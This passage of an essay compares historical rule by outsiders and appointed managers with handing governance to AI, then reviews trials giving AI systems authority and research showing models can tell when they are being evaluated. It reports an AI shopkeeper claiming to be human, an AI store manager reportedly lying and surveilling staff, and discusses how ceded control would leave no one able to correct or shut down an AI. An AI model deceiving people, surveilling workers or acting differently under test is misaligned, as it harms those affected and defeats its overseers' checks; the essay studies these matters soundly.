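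After Kosovo declared independence in February 2008, the UN mission lost most of its role to local ministers and a European Union mission. The polls therefore show what people thought during the UN administration, while they were still waiting for it to end. Solomon Islanders also answered while outsiders were present, but most of them feared the outsiders leaving.

### The Saar

The vote in the Saar, a coal-mining region on Germany's border with France, looks at first like the clearest popular verdict on international rule. The peace treaty after the First World War gave the mines to France and handed the government to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, for fifteen years. The League appointed a five-person commission with only one member from the Saar. Residents could elect an advisory council from 1922, but the commission didn't have to follow its advice. The treaty also provided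 for a vote at the end of the fifteen years, in which the inhabitants would choose between Germany, France and continued League rule.

They voted in January 1935, two years after Hitler came to power. About 90.7% chose Germany, 8.9% chose the League and 0.4% chose France.

The vote to return to Germany is poor evidence of how well the commission had governed. The Saar's people spoke German, regarded themselves as German and had never asked to leave Germany, so most would probably have voted to return however well the League had treated them. Before 1933, every significant party wanted reunification. The Social Democrats and Communists began to support League rule only because the alternative had become a dictatorship that was imprisoning their counterparts in Germany.

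Intimidation makes the result even harder to interpret. The League sent foreign troops to keep order and ran a secret ballot, but Nazi supporters had spent months threatening and boycotting opponents. Many voters feared that the new rulers would find out how they had voted. Those who preferred the League had good reason to keep quiet, because a single vote was unlikely to change the outcome and they would have to live with the winners.

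After the Second World War the Saar was again governed separately from Germany, this time with close ties to France. In 1955, with no Nazi movement to threaten them, about two-thirds of voters rejected a plan to place the region under a European commissioner, and it joined West Germany soon afterwards. National feeling alone was apparently enough to defeat outside rule, though intimidation may have increased the 1935 majority.

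### Cities that hired a ruler

Many northern Italian cities in the late twelfth and thirteenth centuries hired a *podestà*, a professional administrator from another city, to govern them. He ran the courts, kept order and sometimes led the army. He typically served for six months or a year and brought his own judges, notaries and guards. Some cities forbade him to marry a local woman, buy property there or even dine with citizens. When his term ended, he had to stay on while auditors examined his conduct, and the city could hold back part of his pay.

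The economic historian Avner Greif has explained why hiring podestàs worked in Genoa. Rival clans had repeatedly fought for control of the city before it began hiring them in the 1190s. In Greif's account, the podestà had enough armed men to decide a fight between the clans but too few to seize power himself. He received his full reward only if he handed over an intact government at the end of his term. If one clan attacked another, his best option was to side with the victim, because a clan that controlled the city would have no reason to pay him. Each clan could foresee this, so neither had much to gain by attacking.

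For this to work, the podestà needed a reason to protect whoever was under threat and a force too small to keep him in office without permission. He didn't have to be wise or kind. Short terms and the ban on local ties also helped by keeping him from joining a clan.

No one surveyed medieval Genoese about their government, but the city's behaviour is some evidence of what they thought. Genoa appointed outsiders as podestàs for well over a century, with some interruptions and changes to their powers. Each new appointment was a chance to end the practice, and those deciding had seen how the last one turned out. These repeated choices are better evidence than a single enthusiastic vote, because a city is less likely to make the same mistake every year than to make it once.

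However, this evidence shows the views of the people who did the hiring. Leading families controlled the city's councils, and dock workers and servants had little say. They may have been glad of quieter streets, or found the podestà's courts harsh and expensive. Genoa's leaders judged an outsider better than civil war, but they didn't think he was the best ruler imaginable. Greif argues that the system kept the clans from fighting but didn't end their rivalry, and both clans continued to build up their strength.

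The Genoese were endorsing an outsider whom they could send home within a year, so their repeated hiring also can't show what would have happened without the audit and the fixed term. Ezzelino da Romano held office as podestà of Verona in the 1220s and later became its tyrant, ruling through fear until he died in 1259.

### Five hand-picked cases

| Place | Who agreed to outside rule | How long | Who could end it | What the governed said or did |
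|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland | Its legislature, facing bankruptcy | 15 years | The British government | 14% voted for five more years |
| Solomon Islands | Its government and parliament | 14 years | Its own government | 84–90% supported it in surveys from 2007 to 2013 |
| Kosovo | The UN Security Council | Nearly 9 years until independence | The UN Security Council | Satisfaction fell from a majority to a minority |
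| The Saar | The powers that signed the peace treaty | 15 years | Fixed date, then a plebiscite | 9% voted to keep it |
| Genoa | The city's leaders | Up to a year per podestà | The city's leaders | The city kept hiring outsiders |

Outside rulers were more popular where people had invited them and could dismiss them, as in Solomon Islands and Genoa, than where people had done neither, as in Kosovo and the Saar. Newfoundland falls somewhere in between. But the five cases differ in many other ways that could account for this pattern. For example, the outsiders in Solomon Islands also had the least authority, and outside rule in Kosovo and the Saar was delaying a national cause. Support may also explain consent, because a country that expects to welcome foreign police is more likely to invite them.

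How long an administration lasted doesn't seem to predict much about whether people approved of it. Approval barely changed in Solomon Islands over six years of surveys but collapsed in Kosovo in about two.

These five cases are also included because someone asked the governed for their opinion or recorded what they chose. Rulers who permit surveys and honour referendums are probably gentler than those who don't, so the selection leaves out most colonies and nearly all conquests. The next section discusses statistical studies of foreign rule, which cover many more places. The five cases don't have to be representative to show how a vote or survey can be unreliable as testimony.

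In four of these places, people were comparing the outsider with a recent disaster. Newfoundlanders faced default, Solomon Islanders faced armed gangs, Kosovo's Albanians had just come through a war, and the Genoese had been fighting one another. The Saar's own politics had not broken down in this way, and its people voted overwhelmingly to end outside rule. The favourable testimony therefore comes mainly from people whose own institutions had failed, and it is weak evidence of how a well-governed country would respond to a ruler it couldn't remove.

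All five also had someone outside the administration who could end it, so none was a case of ceding control. Newfoundland came closest to losing that power by accident. Its people had been promised their government back, but they had let someone else decide when they were ready. They were self-supporting by 1945 at the latest, but an elected government did not replace the Commission until 1949. A society that gave authority to an AI system "until conditions improve" would face the same difficulty, and if the system itself decided whether conditions had improved, the society might never get that authority back.

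## Measured results of rule by outsiders and experts, and what carries over to AI

Most people who have lived under foreign or appointed rulers were never asked about it in a survey or referendum. Researchers can still measure outcomes such as incomes, schools and infant deaths, which don't depend on anyone's candour or memory. Judging the rulers by these outcomes requires a fair comparison, because rulers choose which places to take over, and a place may do well or badly afterwards for reasons unrelated to how they governed it.

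### Islands the wind made easy to reach

*Colonialism and Modern Income* (Feyrer and Sacerdote, 2006) compared 80 islands in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans. All except Tonga had been colonies, so the comparison is between long and short colonial rule. Each additional century of colonial rule was associated with about 41% higher income per person in 2000.

Europeans might simply have settled the most promising islands first. Feyrer and Sacerdote dealt with this by using wind as an instrumental variable, which here means something that affected how long colonial rule lasted but has no other effect on income today. Sailing ships needed steady winds. Guam lay on a good route between Mexico and the Philippines and became a regular stop for Spanish ships, while Pohnpei, where the winds are calm, was mostly left alone. Steamships later made the wind irrelevant. Using only the differences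 in colonial history that wind could predict, they got an estimate of 44% per century. (Their model uses the logarithm of income, so a coefficient of 0.44 strictly means that income is *e*^0.44, or about 1.55, times as high.)

The close agreement between the two estimates is only limited reassurance. Wind predicted the length of colonial rule weakly, with an F statistic of 6.0, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. A weak instrument tends to bias the result towards the simple comparison it was supposed to check. Wind may also have affected income in other ways. *Reappraising the Legacy of Colonialism* (Bertram, 2007) mentions the objection that good winds gave an island ports and trading networks early, which could have made it richer whoever governed it.

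Bertram's more damaging criticism concerns the data. The Cook Islands supply ten of the 80 observations, and the dataset gives them 13 years of colonial rule, although New Zealand ruled them from 1901 to 1965. Income per person on Tutuila, in American Samoa, appears as $34,364, when the usual figure was around $5,000. Some of these errors make poor islands appear to have short colonial histories, and others make islands with long colonial histories appear rich, so both kinds bias the data towards the result Feyrer and Sacerdote found. The dataset also omits New Zealand's own islands, which are rich and had a fairly short colonial period.

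In a reply, Feyrer and Sacerdote (2007) defended islands as a useful way to study differences in income. The journal version of their original paper (Feyrer and Sacerdote 2009) still reported a robust positive relationship. Bertram himself thinks the best support is their working paper's finding of a similar relationship, about 40% per century, among developing countries that aren't islands.

Even if the relationship is causal, it doesn't apply to all colonial rule. Years as a colony before 1700 made no difference to modern income, while each century of colonial rule after 1700 was associated with about 64% higher income. Feyrer and Sacerdote suggest that colonisers treated native peoples less brutally after the Enlightenment.

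### Indian kings who died without an heir

Britain governed some parts of India through its own officials. In the rest, known as the native states, hereditary kings ran internal affairs while Britain controlled defence and foreign policy. *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (Iyer, 2010) compared how the two kinds of area fared after independence in 1947. On a simple comparison, the directly ruled areas had more productive farms, but the British had tended to annex land with more rain and less rock.

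Between 1848 and 1856, Governor-General Lord Dalhousie tried to annex any native state whose king died without a natural heir, even if the king had adopted an heir. Eight kings in Iyer's data died this way, and Britain took and kept four of their states. Earlier administrators had usually recognised adopted heirs, so nobody could have planned for the policy. Whether a king died without a natural heir in those particular years was mostly luck, so it is a plausible instrument for direct rule.

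The calculation is simple enough to follow for middle schools. The share of villages with one, averaged over 1981 and 1991, was 6.1 percentage points lower in districts where the king had died heirless during Dalhousie's term. Such a death raised the chance of direct rule by 67.3 percentage points. If the death affected schools only by bringing in the British, the effect of direct rule was

−0.061 / 0.673 = −0.091

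About a quarter of villages had a middle school, so a drop of 9.1 percentage points means roughly 37% fewer villages had one. Using the same method, Iyer estimates that direct rule left 46% fewer villages with good roads and raised infant mortality in the early 1990s by 33%.

As a check, she looked at states whose kings died heirless between 1858 and 1884, after Britain had stopped annexing states. She found no significant difference in their public goods overall, though they had fewer primary schools. That supports her reading, but the main result still rests on only four annexed states, regardless of how many villages they contained. When she allowed for the small sample, the overall effect was only just significant.

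Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, extended the study to the censuses of 2001 and 2011 and found no statistically significant gaps by 2011, which they credit to Indian programmes aimed at places with poor services. The middle-school gap was no longer significant in 2001, but mainly because the estimate had become less precise. It was still 8 percentage points, hardly smaller than in 1991. By 2011 it was under one point.

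Researchers studying other outcomes disagree about which areas did better. Kundu and Vats (2021) found investment 8% to 10% lower where Britain had ruled directly. Iyer and Weir cite other work that found more private investment and more cooperation between citizens in those areas.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Feyrer and Sacerdote compare islands that had longer and shorter colonial rule, and their results seem to show that colonial rule helped. Iyer's results seem to show that it did harm, but she answers a different question. She compares parts of India ruled by British officials with parts ruled by kings whom Britain supervised, so both were in the same empire. She says she can't show what India would have been like without colonial rule.

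The studies also measured different outcomes. Iyer had no income figures for districts and relied mainly on services, farming and poverty. A long colonial history could have enriched an island through trade even if its governors built few schools. Islands that still belonged to a rich country in 2000 were about 40% richer than the others. Feyrer and Sacerdote found that this didn't explain their main result, but Bertram points out that a long attachment can also bring aid and easier migration after independence. In that case, some of the extra income would come from ties to a rich country rather than from good government.

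Iyer's explanation for the Indian gap is more useful for thinking about AI. Britain could depose a king for misrule, and did so in 21 of the 71 native states she studied between 1858 and 1947, while a British district officer who did badly was usually just transferred. In native states where Britain had deposed a ruler, services were later no better than in directly ruled areas, so the advantage came from the states whose kings had kept their thrones. Within British India, areas under landlords, who kept their position as long as they paid their taxes, also had worse results than areas where farmers paid the state directly.

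This fits the idea that rulers govern better when someone can remove them, but it doesn't prove it. Every king faced the threat of removal, so Iyer had no kings without it to compare them with. Kings also stayed much longer than British officials, two-thirds of whom had been in their district for less than a year in 1936, so kings might have built schools because they expected to still be in power when the pupils grew up.

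### What a school or an income leaves out

None of these numbers measures whether people valued being ruled. Most of the children in Indian schools in 1981 had been born after the British left, so their schools are weak evidence of how their grandparents felt. The island figures describe people alive in 2000. Puerto Rico had an estimated 60,000 native Taíno before Spanish colonisation and about 1,500 by 1530. Those who died early and left no descendants don't lower the island's average income today. Feyrer and Sacerdote acknowledge that islanders may have been worse off in total since first meeting Europeans, even if the people living there now are richer.

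A person can also be glad of a clinic and still resent the government that built it. Bertram allows that independence may have brought political and psychological gains while slowing growth, and someone who would accept slower growth for those gains isn't making a mistake that an economist could correct. Others prefer the income. It took a vote in 1995 to show that voters in Bermuda, one of the richest islands in the sample, opposed independence by nearly three to one.

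### Hechter on accepting alien rule

In *Alien Rule* (2013), the sociologist Michael Hechter argues that people will accept foreign rulers who govern effectively and fairly. Effective rulers provide security and services, and fair ones don't reserve them for a favoured group. Hechter doesn't think most foreign rulers have governed this way. In his view, people usually resent foreign rulers because those rulers have little reason to govern well, and the resentment would fade if they did.

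One of Hechter's cases is Japan's empire, where Koreans resisted colonial rule more than Taiwanese did. He and his colleagues argue that Japan governed Taiwan more fairly and gave its local elites more reason to cooperate. But Koreans also had a state of their own to lose, since Korea had been a kingdom and Taiwan a province of China. Fear of the police can also keep people from resisting.

The philosopher Lea Ypi wasn't writing about Hechter's book, but her *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, published the same year, gives his critics a different argument. She argues that colonial rule is wrong because it denies people equal and reciprocal terms of political cooperation, and that benefits such as good roads can't make up for this. If she is right, a population could accept an outside ruler and still be wronged.

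Hechter explains what people accept, and Ypi explains what is just, so both could be right. They come closer to disagreeing about people who want a say for its own sake. The Global Dialogues answers about AI making rules suggest that many people do. Kosovo's Albanians wanted independence as well as better electricity. Hechter could reply that such feelings would weaken after years of good government, and they might. But the ruler would then have changed what people want, so their approval would have the same weakness as the vampires' enthusiasm.

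### States that took over school districts

American state governments sometimes take control of a struggling school district from its elected board and give it to their own appointees. Beth Schueler and Joshua Bleiberg studied takeovers between 2011 and 2016. They compared how test scores changed after each takeover with how they changed in districts that kept local control. If scores in the two groups had been changing similarly beforehand, a later difference probably came from the takeover.

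They found no evidence that takeovers raised achievement on average. English scores fell in the first years, and the longer-term effects were less clear. Results varied a lot, though. An earlier study by Schueler and two colleagues had found large gains in maths within two years of a takeover in Lawrence, Massachusetts.

The comparison is limited because states take over districts that are already in trouble. A district might have kept getting worse without the takeover, in which case unchanged scores would be a success. Some states also step in mainly to rescue a district's finances, and test scores wouldn't show whether they succeeded. Still, the result counts against the idea that replacing elected amateurs with appointed professionals reliably improves services. Schueler and Bleiberg also found that poor results predicted a takeover less strongly in districts with more Black students,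 so states don't seem to have chosen districts purely on performance.

### Flint

Michigan applied the same idea to whole cities. Its governor could appoint an emergency manager to take over the powers of the mayor and council in a city with serious money problems. Voters rejected the law granting these powers in November 2012. Legislators passed a similar one the next month and attached spending to it, which under Michigan's constitution protected it from another referendum.

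Emergency managers ran Flint from late 2011 to April 2015. In April 2014, partly to save money while a new pipeline was being built, the city stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began using the Flint River. It did not treat the water to prevent corrosion, so lead from old pipes got into the tap water. The paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha and her colleagues found that the share of young children with elevated lead in their blood rose from 2.4% to 4.9%.

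Residents complained almost immediately about the water's colour and smell. General Motors stopped using the water at an engine plant that autumn because it corroded parts. In January 2015 the state began supplying bottled water to its own employees in Flint, while officials told residents the tap water was safe. The elected council voted 7 to 1 in March to return to Detroit's water, but it had no power to do so, and the emergency manager refused. The city switched back in October, after outside researchers had published evidence of lead.

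The governor appointed a task force, which reported in March 2016. It put most of the blame on the state's environmental regulator, which had failed to require corrosion treatment and had dismissed evidence of a problem. It also found that emergency managers, rather than elected officials, had decided to use the river, and that appointing them had removed the normal checks of local government.

Flint is a single case, so it doesn't show how appointed managers perform on average, and an elected government can contaminate its water too, as Newark's did a few years later. Flint is more informative about what happened after the mistake. Residents could see that something was wrong, and their elected representatives voted to fix it, but the city took another seven months to do so. The residents' reports were also the kind of testimony that deserves trust, because they described brown water rather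 than satisfaction with the government.

### How an AI ruler would differ

All of these rulers needed clean water themselves. That need gives human officials some reason to notice when the water is bad, although they can easily avoid drinking it, as the bottled water in Flint's state offices shows. An AI system would not need clean water, so it would have to learn about the water from sensors and complaints, and then give them enough weight.

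Human administrators also differ from one another. A lazy district officer in British India harmed one district, and the officer in the next might have been better. If copies of a single AI system ran every district, a mistake in one would probably be repeated in all of them. A correction could also reach every district the same afternoon, provided someone was able to make it.

A human ruler eventually leaves, which limits the damage a bad one can do, but an AI system might never have to. Iyer's kings are a reason to think staying permanently could help, since a ruler who expects to stay has more reason to build things that take decades to produce benefits. The risk is that nobody could start over after a bad choice.

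The biggest difference from AI is that in these cases someone had power over the ruler. Britain could depose an Indian king, the governor of Michigan could replace an emergency manager, and London eventually gave Newfoundland a vote. These outside powers often acted late and for their own reasons, and in India the outside power was the empire itself. A society that had ceded control to AI would have no one with power over the AI, so even the good results above come from a kind of rule that society would not have.

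Much of the harm human rulers do, however, comes from wanting things for themselves. Feyrer and Sacerdote write that colonial governors pushed exports partly to pocket some of the money. An AI system without such motives might govern better than any of these people did.

Flint suggests a limit to this argument, because greed isn't needed to explain the decision to use the river. The managers' job was to cut costs, and the river was cheaper. An AI system with the same instructions and no interests of its own could have made the same choice. Removing private greed would solve one problem with human rulers, but a ruler could still be given the wrong goal. An actual AI system might also serve its builder's interests or have picked up unintended aims in training.

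### Lessons from administrative law

Governments already hand decisions to bodies that know more than they do. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) asks what AI governance can learn from administrative law, the rules that control government agencies. He considers letting AI systems help decide how to regulate AI, which is narrower than handing them a whole government, but the difficulty is similar.

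Legislatures and courts face two problems in overseeing an expert agency. The agency understands its field better than they do (information asymmetry), and it can drift from its purpose (preference divergence), perhaps because the industry it regulates has captured it. They have to interfere enough to keep the agency from following its own aims, but not so much that they waste its expertise. Caputo thinks AI presents the same trade-off.

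American law tries to keep expert agencies in check without requiring judges to have the same expertise. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and courts expect Congress to say so explicitly when it delegates a question of major importance. An agency has to give its real reasons for a decision and consider the evidence, so a court can catch a bad process even when it can't tell whether the answer is right. When an agency proposes a rule, the people it would affect can comment, and they often know things that the experts don't, as Flint's residents did.

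Caputo would apply these ideas to AI with limits. For example, an AI system might work out how capable a new model must be to need a full safety evaluation, while an accountable human accepts or rejects the proposal. He suggests that some decisions, such as the military use of autonomous AI, may need to stay with humans or under close human direction. He is more hopeful about AI than about human agencies in one respect, because researchers may be able to learn why a model acted as it did by inspecting its internal workings or reading the reasoning it writes before answering. Nobody can learn an official's reasons in the same way.

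He calls the analysis preliminary, and it leaves open how well the comparison holds when the agent is far more capable than its overseers. A court can order an agency's staff to stop. The agency's safeguards work only if someone outside it can act on what they reveal.

| Safeguard | What it does | Who has to be able to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Limited grant of authority | Sets the agent's purpose and reserves some questions | A legislature that can narrow or withdraw the grant |
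| Reasons and a record | Exposes careless or dishonest decisions | A court that can overturn them |
| Public comment | Brings in objections and local knowledge | Someone who can make the agent take them seriously |
| Human sign-off | Stops a proposal before it takes effect | A person whose refusal is final |
| Inspecting the AI's reasoning | May reveal aims that nobody intended | Someone who can correct the system or shut it down |

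Each of these safeguards suits delegation. After control has been ceded, an AI system could still publish its reasons and invite comments, and people might find this useful. But a citizen who spotted a false reason could object and, like Flint's council, would have no power to change anything.

A society might try to avoid this by building in limits before it gave up control. It could write rules into the system that the system can't change, or have one AI review another's decisions. Fixed rules don't need a person in charge every day, but someone has to correct them when they turn out to be wrong or circumstances change. A reviewing AI could overturn bad decisions only if it didn't share the flaw that caused them, and a copy of the system it was reviewing probably would share it. Independent systems from different developers would be better reviewers, but if people could no longer replace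 them, they would have to choose sufficiently independent ones the first time.

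## Trials in which AI was given authority

Companies and governments have begun giving AI systems some authority, so evidence about AI rule no longer has to come only from human rulers. AI systems have run shops, sat on a company board and held the title of minister. In every case someone could take the authority back, and it was often much smaller than the announcement suggested.

### A shopkeeper called Claudius

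In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put a version of Claude named Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over the office messaging system. In *Project Vend*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes its instructions to generate profits and not let its balance fall below zero.

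Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. After this first phase, in mid-2025, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a shop.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, could now see what each item had cost, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Few weeks now ended in a loss, and the business expanded to New York and London. A judgment of AI shopkeepers based on the first phase would have been out of date within about six months.

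Claudius never had full control of the shop. It could not pay for anything, so it had to ask a human before every purchase. People also stepped in when it made bad decisions. It was ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead when an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. During a vote on a new AI manager's name, another decision went wrong when an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company backed one name. Claudius then announced that staff had elected a human colleague as the actual chief executive, and the overseers had to take control back.

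Adding the AI manager, Seymour Cash, was a small test of whether one AI can keep another in check. Discounts then fell by about 80%. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same model, and that the business may have started making money in spite of Cash. Making Claudius follow a fixed procedure for each request helped more.

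Anthropic suspects that the models made many of the mistakes because they were trained to be helpful, and so did business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, this is a harmless example of an AI in charge putting a habit from its training ahead of the goal in its instructions.

The published results are mostly about sales, profits and discounts, with little on what customers thought of the arrangement. But employees eventually lost interest in tricking Claudius, and Anthropic remarks that having an AI-run business in the office had become "surprisingly normal". People may therefore get used to AI authority quickly, at least when they risk little more than overpaying for a snack.

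### Working for an AI manager

Andon Labs later took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, handed it to an AI agent named Luna to do "whatever it wanted with it". Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired human staff. It decides what to sell and how much to charge, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The staff greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

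These employees are more useful witnesses than Claudius's customers, because they have to deal with an AI's decisions all day. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, lists false statements by Luna, surveillance of employees and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD doesn't present it as an official view, so it is a weak source on its own.

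Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with an AI manager called Mona. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff explained that they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas began putting Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see, which they called the Hall of Shame.

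The shelf is the kind of behavioural evidence Dougherty and colleagues had in mind. People who mock their manager in front of customers probably aren't afraid of it. But the baristas can quit, and they can complain to a human company. Stories like this also spread because they are funny, while weeks when deliveries arrive on time are rarely reported.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced a cabinet that included an AI system called Diella. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he promised that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them entirely free of corruption. Awarding tenders would give Diella real authority, because a company that loses a government contract may have to lay people off. The government gave no details of how humans would oversee Diella or be prevented from manipulating it.

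Diella began as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. According to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026), a state agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a human politician remained in charge. It is unclear whether Diella has ever chosen the winner of a tender on its own.

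The agency that built Diella has since come under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation concerns the agency and doesn't show that Diella made a corrupt decision. But it does expose a gap in the argument for Diella, because the people who build and maintain the technology may have friends and accept favors even if, as Rama had told the *New York Times*, technology has no friends and doesn't accept coffee.

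That remark appears in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), which also describes a lawsuit by Anila Bisha, the actress who provided Diella's face and voice. She says she agreed to be the website's assistant but not a minister, and she wants €1 million in damages. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to continue, so Diella's use is subject to the courts as well as to the prime minister.

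When Rama made his announcement, some Albanians wrote on social media that even Diella would be corrupt in Albania. They were making a prediction, as were the people who told pollsters that AI would govern better. The companies that could testify are those that bid for contracts both before and after Diella took over, particularly those that lost both times. In September 2026 Rama told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), which is much harder to check than a promise about tenders.

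### A board member in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna is Kazakhstan's largest state holding company, worth $96 billion. In October 2025 it made an AI system called SKAI an independent voting member of its board. By early January, SKAI had taken part in six meetings with three to seven questions each, so it had voted on between 18 and 42 questions. According to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), a manager at the company said that SKAI, like the other members, had voted in favour on almost all of them.

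We can learn very little from SKAI's voting record. If everyone else on the board votes yes, SKAI's yes doesn't change the outcome. SKAI may have agreed because the proposals were good or because it agrees with most things, and nobody can tell which until it opposes something. Even then, the human members could outvote it.

SKAI's seat may not have been legal either. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reports that a minority shareholders' association asked the country's financial regulator about the seat. The regulator replied that only a natural person can be a director of a joint-stock company, whoever owns it, and that an independent director needs professional judgement and personal responsibility.

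The fund's head, Nurlan Zhakupov, still expected AI to take part in 70% of management decisions within two years, according to Kazakhstan Today's *Самұрық-Қазына" АҚ бірыңғай корпоративтік ЖИ экожүйесін дамытуда*. In November 2026 anti-corruption officers detained him and other executives. The government appointed a successor on 1 December, according to Trend's *Former Astana mayor Zhenis Kassymbek takes helm of Samruk-Kazyna* (2026). Smolina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*, describes plans to overhaul the whole fund. Nothing reported so far connects SKAI with the alleged crimes or suggests that it detected anything wrong. But the fund said it appointed SKAI partly to make its management more transparent, and a director that sees only what managers show it is badly placed to do that.

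### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the largest plan. In April 2026, its government announced that AI agents would deliver half of its services within two years. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, wrote that AI now "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026).

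Most of this is still a plan. The first phase was spent training staff and surveying services, and the agents were due in the next one, according to *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) from WAM, the UAE's state news agency. AI use is furthest along in the Cabinet's own work. In September the Cabinet launched 32 AI advisers that assess proposed policies and laws and make recommendations, according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (2026). They count as advice on the scale in the first section. The Cabinet also approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions, which is harder to place on that scale because it might do anything from drafting the text to settling routine matters. Emirati specialists quoted in WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026) say the advisers won't replace ministers' judgement.

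How much authority the agents will get depends on which services count towards the UAE's 50% target. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at a finance company, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the target is achievable if it includes services that AI merely assists. He thinks a lack of trust and accountability will hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. A service in which a clerk uses AI to draft letters and one in which an agent rejects visa applications could both count towards the target, though AI makes the decisions only in the second.

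In November the Cabinet approved a strategy with more targets, listed in WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). It aims to cut the time government operations take by at least 50% and improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%. An AI assistant called Mira will be available to the public from March 2027. None of these targets concerns whether a person can get a wrong decision reversed, which mattered greatly to people who received robodebt notices. The government reports 92% customer satisfaction with its priority digital services, but that figure covers ordinary online services from before the agents were introduced. Residents also can't vote the Cabinet out if they dislike the results.

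### Taking authority back

One successful reversal took place at OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that it had limited internal use of a model that works for long periods and later restored it. Because the first decision was reversible, OpenAI could change course and didn't have to get everything right at the start. The company did use its power of recall, but this is its own account and concerns staff using a tool rather than people living under one, so it isn't testimony about being governed.

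A government could switch off its AI agents for a week each year to test whether officials can still process applications without them. If they couldn't, the government would formally hold a veto but be unable to use it in practice.

| Trial | Authority the AI had | Who could overrule it | What is known about results | Reports from people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Stock and prices, with human approval of purchases | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Profits, discounts and refunds | Anecdotes from staff |
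| Andon Market and the Stockholm café | Ordering in both, and hiring and prices at Andon Market | Andon Labs | Mostly anecdotes about mistakes | Anecdotes, and the Hall of Shame |
| Diella | Unclear, despite the promise about tenders | The prime minister and the courts | Little that anyone can check | Predictions on social media |
| SKAI | One board vote, of doubtful legality | The rest of the board | Attendance and votes | None known |
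| UAE agents | Advice to the Cabinet, with services to follow | The Cabinet | Targets for speed and accuracy | Satisfaction with earlier services |

### Why early sites can mislead

Better trials could fill in the last column, but the first places to run them would probably be unusual. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), the economist Hunt Allcott measured how much early sites can mislead. He analysed 111 randomised trials, covering 8.6 million American households, of a programme in which the company Opower sent letters comparing households' energy use with their neighbours'. The letters slightly reduced energy use, but predictions based on detailed data from the first 10 sites substantially overestimated the savings at the next 101.

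Each trial randomly chose which households got letters, so it gave a fair estimate for its own site. But the energy companies that signed up first tended to serve more environmentally minded areas, where people responded more. They also started with the households that used the most energy, which had more to save. Because the ten sites had these traits in common, their good results were weaker evidence than they looked of how well the letters would work elsewhere.

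Governments that give AI authority early will also have things in common. The UAE already had good digital services and plenty of money, and other countries may find the same agents much harder to use. The setting of a trial can also make AI perform worse than it would elsewhere. Anthropic's employees spent months trying to trick Claudius, and when Anthropic lent it to the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters found creative ways to get free goods. A shop with ordinary customers might have done better. Before applying a trial's result to a new place, someone has to work out whether the original setting helped or hurt the AI's performance.

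### Short, small and temporary

SKAI's published voting record covers about three months, which is too short to show whether people lose skills, or whether they still approve once the novelty has worn off. Newfoundlanders' goodwill towards their appointed commission took nearly two years to fade.

Scale matters because a small trial leaves everything around it under human control. A customer who dislikes Luna's prices can go to the shop next door, but couldn't if Luna ran every shop in the city. Developers also give a small trial more attention than they could give each of a thousand towns.

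People also behave differently when they know that an arrangement is temporary. In the 1970s the American government offered families in Seattle and Denver a guaranteed income, partly to see whether they would work less. Most families joined for either three years or five, and those with five years cut their working hours more. Someone who will need her job again in three years has a reason to keep it. Similarly, people who will get their elected council back on a known date have reason to keep up with local politics, and they may put up with decisions they would fight if the arrangement were permanent.

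### When the system recognises a test

An AI system, unlike a drug, can sometimes tell that it is in a trial. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had AI models judge which were which. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group.

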